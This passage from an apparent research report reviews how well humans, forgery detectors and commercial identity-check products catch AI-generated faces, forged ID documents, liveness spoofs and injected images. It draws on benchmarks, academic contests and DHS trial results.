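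Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the same people judge both sets of faces under the same conditions. They show that the choice of generator matters, sometimes more than its age. Rehman and colleagues' participants caught 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces but about 90% of the diffusion ones, although diffusion is the newer technique. StyleGAN2 specialises in faces, while general-purpose models generate other images too. Kim and Kim found a smaller gap between two generators of the same age.

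Accuracy stops being a useful measure once people are guessing. Participants were already guessing when shown StyleGAN2 faces in 2022, so later improvements in specialised face generators could hardly show up in their scores. Since then, it has become possible for anyone to ask a chatbot for a particular face in a particular setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this change with pictures that leading generators from 2022 to 2025 made from the same request for a university presentation. The pictures become much more realistic, but nobody measured how many people each one would fool.

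Kim and Kim's portraits are from July 2025, before Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2 were available. Researchers could measure the pace of change properly by recreating the same 70 portraits with a newer generator and having a similar group of people judge them. No one appears to have published such a repeat yet.

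## Benchmarks of software that detects forged documents

Software can detect signs of forgery too faint for a reviewer to see. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are labeled collections of genuine and forged documents. Published equal error rates range from zero to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Most of that variation depends on how the forgeries reached the detector and how closely the test resembled its training data.

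### What detectors look for

The printer dots in a photographed print and the moiré in a photographed screen repeat at regular intervals, so many detectors apply a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings. A grid of dots appears in the transform as sharp peaks at a few spacings. Das and colleagues describe a two-stage detector. One neural network checks for signs that the picture was assembled from parts. If it finds none, a second network uses the Fourier transform to classify the card as real, printed or shown on a screen.

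Editing leaves different traces. A camera's sensor and processing software add faint noise to every picture, and a face or date pasted in from elsewhere interrupts it. TruFor, which did poorly on AI-edited receipts, looks for these interruptions. According to *FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), it extracts the noise, combines it with the colour image and produces a map of suspicious areas, a second map showing how far to trust the first, and a score for the whole picture. Other programs look for a sharp border around a pasted patch or a sudden change in image compression.

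Detectors can also check the text for wrong fonts or spacing, malformed characters, and fields that contradict each other, such as an expiry date earlier than the issue date.

The table shows which clues remain when a forger injects an image instead of showing a fake to a camera.

| Clue | Fake shown to a camera | Edited photograph injected | Wholly generated image injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer dots or moiré | Usually present | Missing | Missing |
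| Break in camera noise | Often hidden under the new photograph's own noise | Present unless the editing removes it | Missing, because no authentic area remains to compare |
| Wrong font or spacing | Present if the forger made a mistake | Same | Same |
| Contradictory fields | Present if the forger made a mistake | Same | Same |

Many of the most successful detectors rely on the first of these clues. AI editing weakens the noise and border clues as well. According to *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), it can remove the sharp edges and local inconsistencies that older tampering detectors need, and developers have rarely tested detectors for AI-generated pictures on documents. Errors in the text, if the forger makes any, survive every route, but many detectors can't use them. *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), an entry to a contest on forged text images, describes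 a leading type of tampering detector as good at flagging visual edits but unable to detect changes of meaning.

### Edited text and swapped faces

The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland created FantasyID to test detectors on injected images. The law restricts tampering with official documents, so the researchers invented identity cards in thirteen designs and ten languages, with made-up details and photographs of real people. They printed 362 cards on plastic and captured each with two phones and an office scanner, which gave 1,086 genuine images. They made the forgeries by swapping faces or replacing text in the digital files.

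Korshunov and colleagues then ran four existing detectors on the collection without further training. They set each detector's threshold so that it missed 10% of the forgeries in one part of FantasyID, then applied the same threshold to another part, where the genuine cards had new designs. The average error in the table is the mean of the missed-forgery rate and the false-alarm rate. The text results come from the larger of two sets of text edits.

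| Detector | Genuine cards rejected | Text edits missed | Swapped faces missed | Average error, text | Average error, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFusion | 47.7% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 23.9% | 37.8% |
| TruFor | 62.0% | 0.1% | 34.7% | 31.1% | 48.3% |
| UniFD | 92.7% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FatFormer | 92.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 46.7% | 58.2% |

MMFusion and TruFor caught almost every text edit, so nearly all of their 24% and 31% error on text came from rejecting genuine cards. Their scores separated edited cards from genuine ones almost perfectly, and a better threshold would have removed most of the errors. A bank can't pick that threshold afterwards, because it doesn't know which applications are forged. With swapped faces, the scores of forged and genuine cards overlapped. The face-swapping program blurred the border between the new face and the card, which removed the cut edge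 that TruFor is good at finding.

UniFD and FatFormer did no better than guessing on either kind of forgery. Their developers built them to recognise wholly generated pictures, and both shrink an image to 224 pixels a side, which blurs small text edits. Das and colleagues quote error ranges of 24–31% for text and 37–58% for faces in their account of a later contest, but those figures, including FatFormer's 58%, come from this test.

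That contest was the DeepID challenge, which Idiap ran at a computer vision conference in 2025. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025), in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*, report that 26 teams submitted detectors. The teams could train on FantasyID, but 70% of their final score came from a hidden set of 20,000 images of real documents from the company PXL Vision, some of them forged by the organisers. Six teams beat TruFor at telling genuine documents from forged ones. The organisers scored them with

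F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Team | FantasyID | Real documents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.788 |
| AG, with a detector called EdgeDoc | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
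| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| TruFor, unchanged | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.706 |

The Sunlight team, from Sun Yat-sen University in China, was almost perfect on the invented cards and much weaker on the real ones. UAM-Biometrics, led from a university in Madrid, had the opposite result. It trained TruFor further on FantasyID but penalised the model whenever its internal representation of a picture drifted from the original TruFor's. This probably kept the model from specialising too much in the invented cards.

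Sunlight noticed that FantasyID's genuine images were more lightly compressed than its forged ones. A detector could therefore get many answers right by recognising the compression, a clue that a real forgery might not contain. Sunlight recompressed its training images at random levels, which should have made this clue less useful to its own detector. Scores on FantasyID may still overstate how well some of the other detectors recognise forgery.

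Logical checks on the fields added little. A team called Reagvis combined TruFor with simple measurements of edges and fonts and with six tests of the dates, such as whether the holder's age was plausible. The combination scored 0.709, against 0.706 for TruFor alone. The date tests can't detect a swapped portrait or a changed surname, because neither makes the dates inconsistent.

The hardest forgeries changed one field on a real document, either the birth date, expiry date, surname or first name. The organisers made these edits with a text-editing model they had trained further on such documents, and blended the new text into the card. No team's detector did better than chance on them. Teams also had to mark the altered pixels, which Korshunov and colleagues graded with a correlation score, where 0 means the marked pixels are unrelated to the altered ones. Every team scored close to 0 on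 the blended edits. The share of pixels marked correctly would have hidden this failure, because a program that marks every pixel as genuine is right about nearly all of them.

Small input images are part of the difficulty. When one team doubled the width and height of the images it gave TruFor, from 512 to 1,024 pixels, TruFor's score for locating edits rose from 0.616 to 0.700. A birth date covers so little of a card that shrinking the image can erase the evidence of an edit.

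### Printed cards and photographed screens

A separate series of contests, held with the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), covers presentation attacks. The first two contests used the same 23,851 test images of ID cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The forgeries were paper and plastic prints, cards shown on screens, and cards with altered portraits or text. The organisers kept the images secret, so the results for the two years are comparable.

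The first contest, in 2024, drew only eight entries from five teams, according to Biometric Update's *ID card PAD competition at IJCB 2025 builds on lessons*. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) compares the best 2024 entry with the 2025 winners. One 2025 track required all teams to train on the same 12,000 images of mock-up cards, and an open track let teams use any data they had.

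| Best entry | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected, 10% of forgeries missed | Genuine cards rejected, 1% of forgeries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21.87% | 46% | 91% |
| 2025, shared mock-ups | 11.34% | 13% | 61% |
| 2025, open track | 6.36% | 3% | 23% |

The equal error rate roughly halved in a year, even without company data. But at a setting that would satisfy a cautious bank, the best detector trained on mock-ups rejected six in ten honest customers. Some entries took one or two minutes per image, which Tapia and colleagues consider too slow for signing up customers online. The organisers left out injected images, so none of these rates applies to them.

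The shared training set probably misled some of the detectors, because its "genuine" cards were ones the organisers had printed on plastic, whereas in the test a printed plastic card counted as a forgery. Printed forgeries were the hardest type in that track. Panama's card was the hardest of the four in both tracks, and the shared training set contained no cards from Panama.

The third contest, in 2026, added passports and drew 63 teams. Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports*, report that Incode, a company that sells identity checks, won both tracks. They give its results as a weighted score:

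score = 0.2 × *R*₁₀ + 0.3 × *R*₅ + 0.5 × *R*₁

*R*₁₀ is the share of genuine documents that a detector rejects when it misses 10% of forgeries, and *R*₅ and *R*₁ are the shares it rejects when it misses 5% and 1%. A lower score is better. The winning score on shared data improved from 40.48% in 2025 to 27.82%, but in the open track it worsened from 14.76% to 68.71%.

The open track's test had changed. According to the contest's website, IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026, the genuine examples were now volunteers' own identity cards, the forgeries were copies of those same cards, and plastic copies counted as prints. A detector therefore couldn't succeed by learning that one group of people or one card design was usually fake. Facephi, which helps to organise the contest, claims in *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents* (2026) that error rates have fallen every year in both tracks.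 The open track's scores don't show this, and the change of test makes the claim hard to judge. Facephi also concedes that no system has a low error rate on documents from every country.

### Nine models on AI-edited cards

The forgeries in the contests predate the newest editing models. Das and colleagues came closer to current practice in their July 2026 survey. They made 140 cards whose text and portraits came from generative editing, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, for a total of 560 images. They added 136 images of genuine documents, some with the same layouts as the forgeries.

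The benchmark covered nine publicly available models, none of which had seen the cards or their layouts before. Four were general-purpose AI models, which had to judge each picture and state how confident they were. Researchers had trained the other five on earlier collections of forged documents or images. At the default threshold of 0.5, a model gives whichever answer it rates as more likely.

| Model | Forgeries missed at 0.5 | Genuine rejected at 0.5 | Equal error rate | Genuine rejected, 5% missed | Genuine rejected, 1% missed |
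|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 32.35% | 78.24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 58.82% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 59.31% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2 | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 85.29% | 97.06% |
| Model by Chen and colleagues | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 64.71% | 79.41% |
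| EdgeDoc | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.06% | 97.79% |
| Sunlight | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
| Model by Li and colleagues | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 97.06% | 100.00% |

When missed forgeries were limited to 1%, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents. Results at the default threshold are misleading for some models. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine documents at that setting because it tended to accept genuine and forged documents alike, and it missed more than a third of the forgeries.

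The figures at a 1% missed-forgery rate are fragile because they depend on fewer than six of the 560 images. Each card appears in four images, so two convincing cards could decide where the threshold falls. At a 5% missed-forgery rate, which depends on 28 images, GPT-5 rejected about a third of the genuine documents and every other model rejected at least 58%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have identical missed-forgery rates and identical average scores on the forgeries, to three decimal places, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

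Sunlight's detector had scored 0.991 on FantasyID but did no better than guessing on these printed cards. It was at a disadvantage because it had been trained on digital edits. Printing and photographing a card hides many of the traces that an editing detector needs, as it does with morphs. A bank that wants to stop both injected images and printed cards would need detectors for each.

Das and colleagues queried the general-purpose models on 1 June 2026, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 both date from 2025. Newer general-purpose models overtook young adults at detecting synthetic portraits in July 2026, so newer models would probably do better than these on identity documents too. Nobody seems to have published that test yet.

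Language skills may help these models where pixel analysis fails. Das and colleagues' survey cites an experiment on FantasyID's altered text in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, clearly beat open models, including two trained specifically to detect image forgery. It identified mismatched fonts and logical contradictions. Small general-purpose models did much worse in another study the survey cites, with equal error rates above 45% on photographed cards until researchers trained them for the task.

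### Low error rates in narrow tests

Several detectors have done far better than any of these. Das and colleagues cite FakeIDet, which researchers trained on small patches of real Spanish identity cards. Its equal error rate was 0% on DLC-2021, a public dataset not used in its training. Another detector had a rate of 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones.

A method called few-shot learning lets developers adapt a detector to a new country with little data. A network turns each picture into an embedding, as in face recognition. The developers then average the embeddings of a few genuine cards to get a single typical point, or prototype:

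*p* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) ÷ *n*

They do the same for the forgeries, and the detector gives a new picture the label of the nearer prototype. A team led by Rocamora tried this on real cards from Chile, Honduras, Nicaragua and El Salvador. With cards from only 50 people in a new country, the equal error rate averaged 3.10%. When the detector missed 5% of the forgeries, it rejected 2.80% of the genuine cards, while most models in the nine-model test rejected 61% or more.

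These tests had only prints and photographed screens as forgeries. DLC-2021's cards are laminated paper mock-ups, and Das and colleagues class its attacks as simple. Card designs differ between countries, but the printer dots and moiré stay much the same, which helps explain why 50 people were enough. An injected image has neither, and its embedding could easily fall nearer to the genuine prototype. Nobody has shown that a few examples are enough to train a detector to recognize injected images.

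A model's error rate can vary greatly from one test to another. DINOv2, a general image model that researchers often use as a starting point for document detectors, had an equal error rate as low as 4.33% without special training, according to one study that Das and colleagues cite. When Das and colleagues tested it themselves, the rate was 29.41%, although they had trained it further on two collections of printed and photographed cards.

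### Why detectors train on mock-ups

Developers would avoid many of these failures if they could train on large numbers of genuine documents from many countries. The GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts how anyone may collect, store and share such images, and researchers can't publish strangers' passports. Das and colleagues reviewed nine public collections or families of collections from 2019 to 2025 and found only one made from real identity documents. It contains 48,400 small patches from the cards of 30 people, cut up so that nobody can identify the cardholders. A detector can learn a card's texture from these patches, but it can't learn the layout or compare one field with another.

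The other collections use mock-ups or artificial images. The largest, IDNet, has 837,060 images, but none are photographs of cards, so they lack the blur, glare and noise of a picture taken by a customer. No single collection covers physical fakes, digital edits and wholly generated documents.

Detectors trained on some mock-ups also learn to ignore some of the tampering they are meant to find. A widely used family called MIDV began with 50 sample documents from Wikimedia Commons, from which its makers had digitally removed the word "specimen". Later collections labelled copies of these images as genuine. In their paper on FantasyID, Korshunov and colleagues object that this biases detectors, because the "genuine" examples already contain an edit.

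Companies that check identities can train on the millions of real images they have. The open track of the 2025 IJCB contest shows how much this can help. The organisers entered three baseline detectors of their own, trained partly or wholly on private data.

| Entry | Training images | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 268,000 private | 6.07% |
| Incode | 218,000, mostly the company's own | 6.36% |
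| Baseline 2 | 120,000: private genuine cards, public forgeries | 7.10% |
| Baseline 3 | 323,000: all the private images plus public ones | 8.86% |
| IDVC | 140,000 private, mostly Chilean | 23.87% |
| Idiap | Shared mock-ups plus 54,000 private, mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours | 31.94% |
| InvestigAI | 136,000 public | 34.64% |

The four best entries all had large private collections of genuine cards. Replacing the private forgeries with public ones raised the error rate by only one percentage point, so the genuine cards seem to matter more. A study that Das and colleagues cite also concluded that good genuine images help a detector more than extra forgeries do. Adding public mock-ups to the private data made the result worse.

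Private training data helped little when it came from the wrong countries. Idiap's equal error rate was 14.12% when it trained only on the shared mock-ups, which covered 24 countries, and 31.94% after it added thousands of real documents from around Switzerland. The organisers' baselines had an advantage, since their private training images may resemble the test images more closely than a competitor's could.

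Company data made less difference in the DeepID challenge. On the real documents, UAM-Biometrics came first and Incode second, although Incode had trained its models on about 100,000 document images and UAM-Biometrics had trained only on FantasyID. UAM-Biometrics started from TruFor, though, a model already trained on 876,000 other images. Korshunov and colleagues think Incode may have trained on similar real documents, which would explain why its performance dropped less than most teams' between the invented cards and the real ones.

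Outsiders can't check a company's results on its own data or find out which countries or groups its detector works poorly for. The organisers of DeepID partly solved this by running the teams' software on an isolated server, so that the real documents never left it. Das and colleagues suggest similar controlled access for researchers, with records of who used the data. But DeepID teams couldn't train on the hidden documents, so this arrangement helps more with testing detectors than with building better ones.

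Microblink, a company that sells document checks, has tried to improve the public data. Its *FREUID Challenge* describes a collection that combines edits made with widely available AI tools with printed and physically altered fakes. The collection covers types of document that others neglect. D'elia reports in *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* that 266 teams had submitted over 4,100 models and experiments by July 2026. He stresses that a model that does well under controlled conditions may struggle with unfamiliar documents and cameras, but gives no error rates.

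## Independent trials of commercial document and selfie checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) invites vendors to submit products, tests them all on the same people, documents and phones, and publishes the error rates. Buyers therefore do not have to rely on vendors' own figures.

### The Rally and its predecessor

DHS held the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025 at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory in Upper Marlboro that staff can rearrange to imitate real settings. NIST, the Transportation Security Administration and Homeland Security Investigations' forensic laboratory collaborated on it, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally*. Separate tracks tested document checks, liveness checks and whether software could match a selfie to the portrait on a document.

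DHS identifies the products only by number. Several vendors have since announced which number was theirs, mostly to advertise good results. For each measure, DHS set a pass mark, which it called the "threshold", and a stricter "goal".

An earlier trial, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration of 2024, had the same three parts. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes its document test, in which 12 products judged 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS has withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*, but Arun Vemury, who directs the DHS biometrics centre, said the error rates "were quite large". DHS did say that accuracy depended on the issuing state and the phone, and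 it advised organisations to choose products with error rates below 10%. NIST's 10% caps on missed forgeries and false alarms come from that advice.

DHS also worked out how the products would perform together. An applicant has to pass all three checks, so wrongful rejections add up. If each check accepted 77% of honest people and the errors were independent, only 46% would pass all three. This is close to the DHS result reported in SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026), where the median of 3,024 combinations accepted 46% of genuine users and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC, a contractor whose researchers work on the trials, sells testing, so it benefits when buyers distrust vendors' claims.

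### Seven document checks

In the 2025 document track, five of the seven products exceeded the limit for missed forgeries and four exceeded the limit for false alarms. Only one product met both limits, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Microblink (2026), which made that product, says the limit was 10%, the same as NIST's cap. On this evidence, the other six would have fallen short of the US government's guideline.

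| System | Forgeries missed | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just under 5.7% | Missed the pass mark |
| 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| 5 (Incode) | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| 6 (Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% |

The exact figures for systems 5 and 6 come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. System 6 met the goal for missed forgeries and system 5 met the one for false alarms, but no product met both. A bank using system 5 would have turned away fewer than one in 100 honest customers and accepted about one forgery in seven. The company behind system 5 won both tracks of the 2026 academic contest on forged documents.

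The difference between the two products could come from where each vendor set its threshold. A sensitivity measure that psychologists use for human judges helps separate a product's ability to tell documents apart from its strictness. If the products' scores follow bell curves, system 6 had a sensitivity of about 4.2 and system 5 about 3.6. Microblink's product therefore seems to have been both stricter and better at telling the documents apart.

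System 4 had a sensitivity of −0.6 or lower, so it did worse than guessing. It rejected nearly every genuine document but accepted more than one forgery in ten. A forged card was over three times as likely to pass as a genuine one. A fault in the software or its settings seems more likely than excessive caution, which would have led the product to reject the forgeries too. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) claims that nearly half of the products did no better than chance.

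Sources disagree about which states' documents DHS used. Biometric Update names Maryland and California. Microblink reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, plus thousands of fakes. Microblink is probably right about the genuine documents, because it took part in the trial and its count is more exact. The two states that Biometric Update names may be the ones the forgeries imitated, although its sentence on the subject is incomplete. The number of states matters because a trial on two card designs would provide little evidence about how the checks perform on cards from the other 48 states.

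### Matching a selfie to the portrait

Face comparison was the strongest of the three steps. Sixteen products compared selfies from 1,632 volunteers with the portraits on identity documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the pass marks and five met all the goals. Three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs. Some products had trouble cropping the portrait out of the picture of the document, a step that caused 55% of the errors in the 2024 trial.

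Paravision, a US face recognition company, had the lowest false match rate. Its software made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, or about one in 300,000, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. DHS used three phone models, and comparing each volunteer's selfie from each phone with every other volunteer's document would produce about that many pairs (1,632 × 1,631 × 3 = 7,985,376).

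Most of those pairs are easy to tell apart, since they include men compared with women and teenagers compared with pensioners, but a thief can choose a stolen licence whose holder looks like them. When DHS counted only pairs of people with similar demographics, the median product's false match rate was 11 times as high. With that increase, a product that just met NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 would falsely match about 1 in 900 pairs. Only seven of the 16 products had acceptable rates on these pairs, and only Paravision stayed below 1 in 10,000. Shufti, which met all the goals on ordinary pairs, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts, or 1 in 5,000.

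If the impostors were ordinary volunteers, as the arithmetic suggests, they used their own unaltered faces. These rates would then apply to a lookalike with a stolen document, but they don't measure how the products would handle a morph or a face swap like the one in the ABN AMRO case.

### Active and passive liveness checks

An *active* liveness check requires the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and analyses the response. A printed photograph can't blink, and its parts all move together, whereas the nose moves across the cheek when a real head turns. A *passive* check requires no action and analyses the selfie for signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper, the pixels of a screen or the edge of a mask. Passive checks are faster and easier for customers, but they usually collect less information.

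DHS tested active and passive products differently. Volunteers used the active products from start to finish, while the passive products analyzed images that staff had already collected. The labels are loose, since Identy.io entered the active track even though it says its product requires no gestures (*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*, 2026).

The trial covered 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack, according to Paravision (2026). Class A attacks used cheap fakes such as printouts and screens, class B used masks and cut-out photographs, and class C required special hardware or more money. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the results for six active and 12 passive products.

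| | Active (6) | Passive (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the pass mark for missed attacks | 3 | 1 |
| Met the pass mark for false alarms | 2 | 8 |

Most passive products rarely rejected genuine users, but all except one let too many fakes through. The exception, Paravision's P9, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected about 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Paravision says the next-best passive product missed eight times as many attacks, which would be about 14%.

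Among the active products, only Idemia's A5 met every pass mark. It missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Only Identy.io's A2, of the 18 products, stopped every attack, but it rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit. Identy.io says the rate was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones. A product that stops all of 100 attacks could still have a true missed-attack rate of up to about 3%.

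DHS publishes each product's rate of missed attacks only for the type of attack it handled worst, according to Incode, which entered products in both tracks. A product that stopped every printout, screen and cut-out but missed 13% of one kind of mask would be listed at 13%. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive product from Aware, a Massachusetts biometrics company, stopped every class C attack. But only Paravision's passive product met the pass mark, so Aware's must have failed on one of the cheaper attacks.

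It's hard to tell whether liveness checks improved between the 2024 and 2025 trials. In 2024, DHS wanted active products to reject fewer than 3% of genuine users, but their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. The limit was 5% in 2025, so the two products that met it may not have been better than their predecessors. Four of 21 products stopped every attack in 2024, compared with one of 18 in 2025, but the attacks may have become harder to stop.

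In 2024, active checks also rejected 20% of genuine users aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. Paravision says DHS again found higher error rates among older users on some active products in 2025.

### Honest people in bad light

Customers at home may take selfies in poor light with nobody to help. In September 2024, researchers from SAIC and DHS measured how much this matters by photographing 634 volunteers with three phones and running the pictures through nine commercial passive checks (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*). The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a product as passing if it rejected fewer than 3% on the phone where it performed worst.

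| Setting | Products that passed | Average share of genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Automatic capture by an app, no staff | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Near darkness, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 | 14% |

One product rejected nobody in office light and 66% of people in near darkness on an iPhone 14, yet only 4% on a Samsung phone in the same darkness. Averages hide such failures, so Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the setting from the effects of the product and phone. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

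odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Near darkness roughly quadrupled the odds of a false rejection, and automatic capture roughly doubled them. A typical product that rejected 1.4% of people in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in near darkness. Some of the automatic-capture effect may come from lighting, because that setting also had warmer light from a different direction.

Howard and colleagues tested only genuine users, so their experiment doesn't show whether bad light also helps an attacker. But if DHS again used well-lit, supervised pictures, as it did in 2024, the experiment suggests that the Rally's false-alarm rates for passive checks are optimistic.

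A separate study for the US General Services Administration, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), came closer to ordinary use because participants photographed themselves and their identity cards with their own phones. It does not name the five vendors whose products it tested. SAIC reports that the median product accepted only 85% of genuine users, and the rates differed significantly between demographic groups.

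### Did DHS test AI forgeries or injected images?

Incode's posts give conflicting accounts of what DHS tested. After the document track, the company wrote that DHS had tested products against synthetic documents, deepfakes and injection attacks, and that Incode's product had resisted injection "within RIVR's evaluation framework". Its later post about the whole Rally describes the second track only as document validation and the third as a test with printed photos, video replays, masks and similar methods. That post doesn't mention an injection test.

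The later post matches what DHS has said. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* reports that DHS described the liveness track as a test against people who impersonate others with "high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks, and other techniques". The description doesn't mention injection, though "other techniques" could cover almost anything. For the document track, *Inside DHS’s RIVR* (Singal, 2026) lists genuine and counterfeit identity documents and smartphone images.

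The forgeries were almost certainly physical cards. Homeland Security Investigations' forensic laboratory helped supply them, and Microblink says the organisers checked all the test materials with multispectral instruments, which examine a document under several kinds of light, such as ultraviolet, and can't be used on a picture file. Some of the fake cards could have been printed from AI-made images, but Incode's first post is the only account of the track that mentions this. The results therefore show how well products caught counterfeit cards in front of a camera, not what would happen to an AI-generated image sent straight into the system.

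DHS seems to regard this as a gap. It has started a second Rally with a deepfake detection benchmark and harder test data, and it plans to name the vendors in the third, according to *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026).

The Rally has other limits. Its documents came from US states, so the results may not apply to passports or foreign cards. Each product ran with fixed settings, although Incode notes that vendors keep adjusting them in real use. The products ran without a reviewer or a check against official records. Vendors also chose whether to enter, and only seven entered the document test in 2025, compared with 12 the year before.

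### Testing defences against injection

Injecting an image avoids the loss of quality that comes from filming it off a screen. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, explains that good liveness checks now detect screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to inject images instead. Kévin Carta directs CLR Labs, a French company that tests such defences, and edited the European standard for testing them.

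Carta distinguishes two ways to inject false images. The attacker can make the system accept a false camera as a real one, or replace the authentic images between the camera and the software that checks them. The injected material may be a stolen recording, an altered recording such as a face swap, or a fully synthetic face.

Some defences protect the route the images take by checking that the camera and app are authentic, looking for anomalies in the session data, and making the app hard to tamper with. Others examine the images for signs of a replay or AI generation. Giving the user unpredictable instructions also helps, because an old recording can't respond to them, although a live face swap can. Protecting the route doesn't depend on flaws in the picture, which is an advantage as generators improve, but the attacker controls the phone the app runs on.

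The European standard, CEN/TS 18099, dates from November 2024. The laboratory first looks for any injection attack that gets past the system. If it finds one, it tries to repeat the attack, then rates its difficulty. The standard's three levels differ in the number of attacks and days of testing. Work on an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, began in January 2025.

A pass means that one laboratory found no repeatable way to fool the system within a set number of days. It doesn't give a missed-attack rate that a bank could compare with the Rally's 1.7% or 3.3%. Carta also warns in the slides that no system is invulnerable.

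In 2021, France became the first country to certify remote identity checks, and its scheme requires testers to try injection attacks as well as masks and forged documents. Other European providers are now catching up. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers, companies the EU approves for services such as legally binding electronic signatures, have until the end of 2026 to complete tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and face matching.

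Few companies have public results so far. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's defence blocked every attack in an assessment by the laboratory BixeLab, and describes the group of vendors with confirmed compliance as exclusive. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reports that more laboratories are qualifying to run such tests. Vendors have little reason to announce a failure, so published passes can't show what share of products would pass.

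In February 2026, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories still considered both the defences and the tests immature, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* reports that DHS requested software to protect live video and required it to differ from existing liveness checks.

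### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

If an attacker gets an image into the system, software may still recognise it as AI-made. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such software works on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The material came from social media and from people who had submitted suspicious files to a detection service.

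The study scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading open detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on earlier benchmarks. Detectors that had scored close to 1 were therefore close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, as did open ones after further training on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

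These figures may not carry over to identity checks. Clips on social media have often been cut, captioned and compressed several times, which can destroy the traces detectors rely on. An identity check uses a short, fresh recording of one face, and the company can require good lighting and a second attempt. But a fraudster can choose the generator and test the result beforehand. Generators and detectors have also changed since 2024.

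Microblink said in announcing its Rally results that it achieved "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing". The announcement doesn't name the test or give the number of deepfakes in it.

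## Fraud counts from companies and authorities

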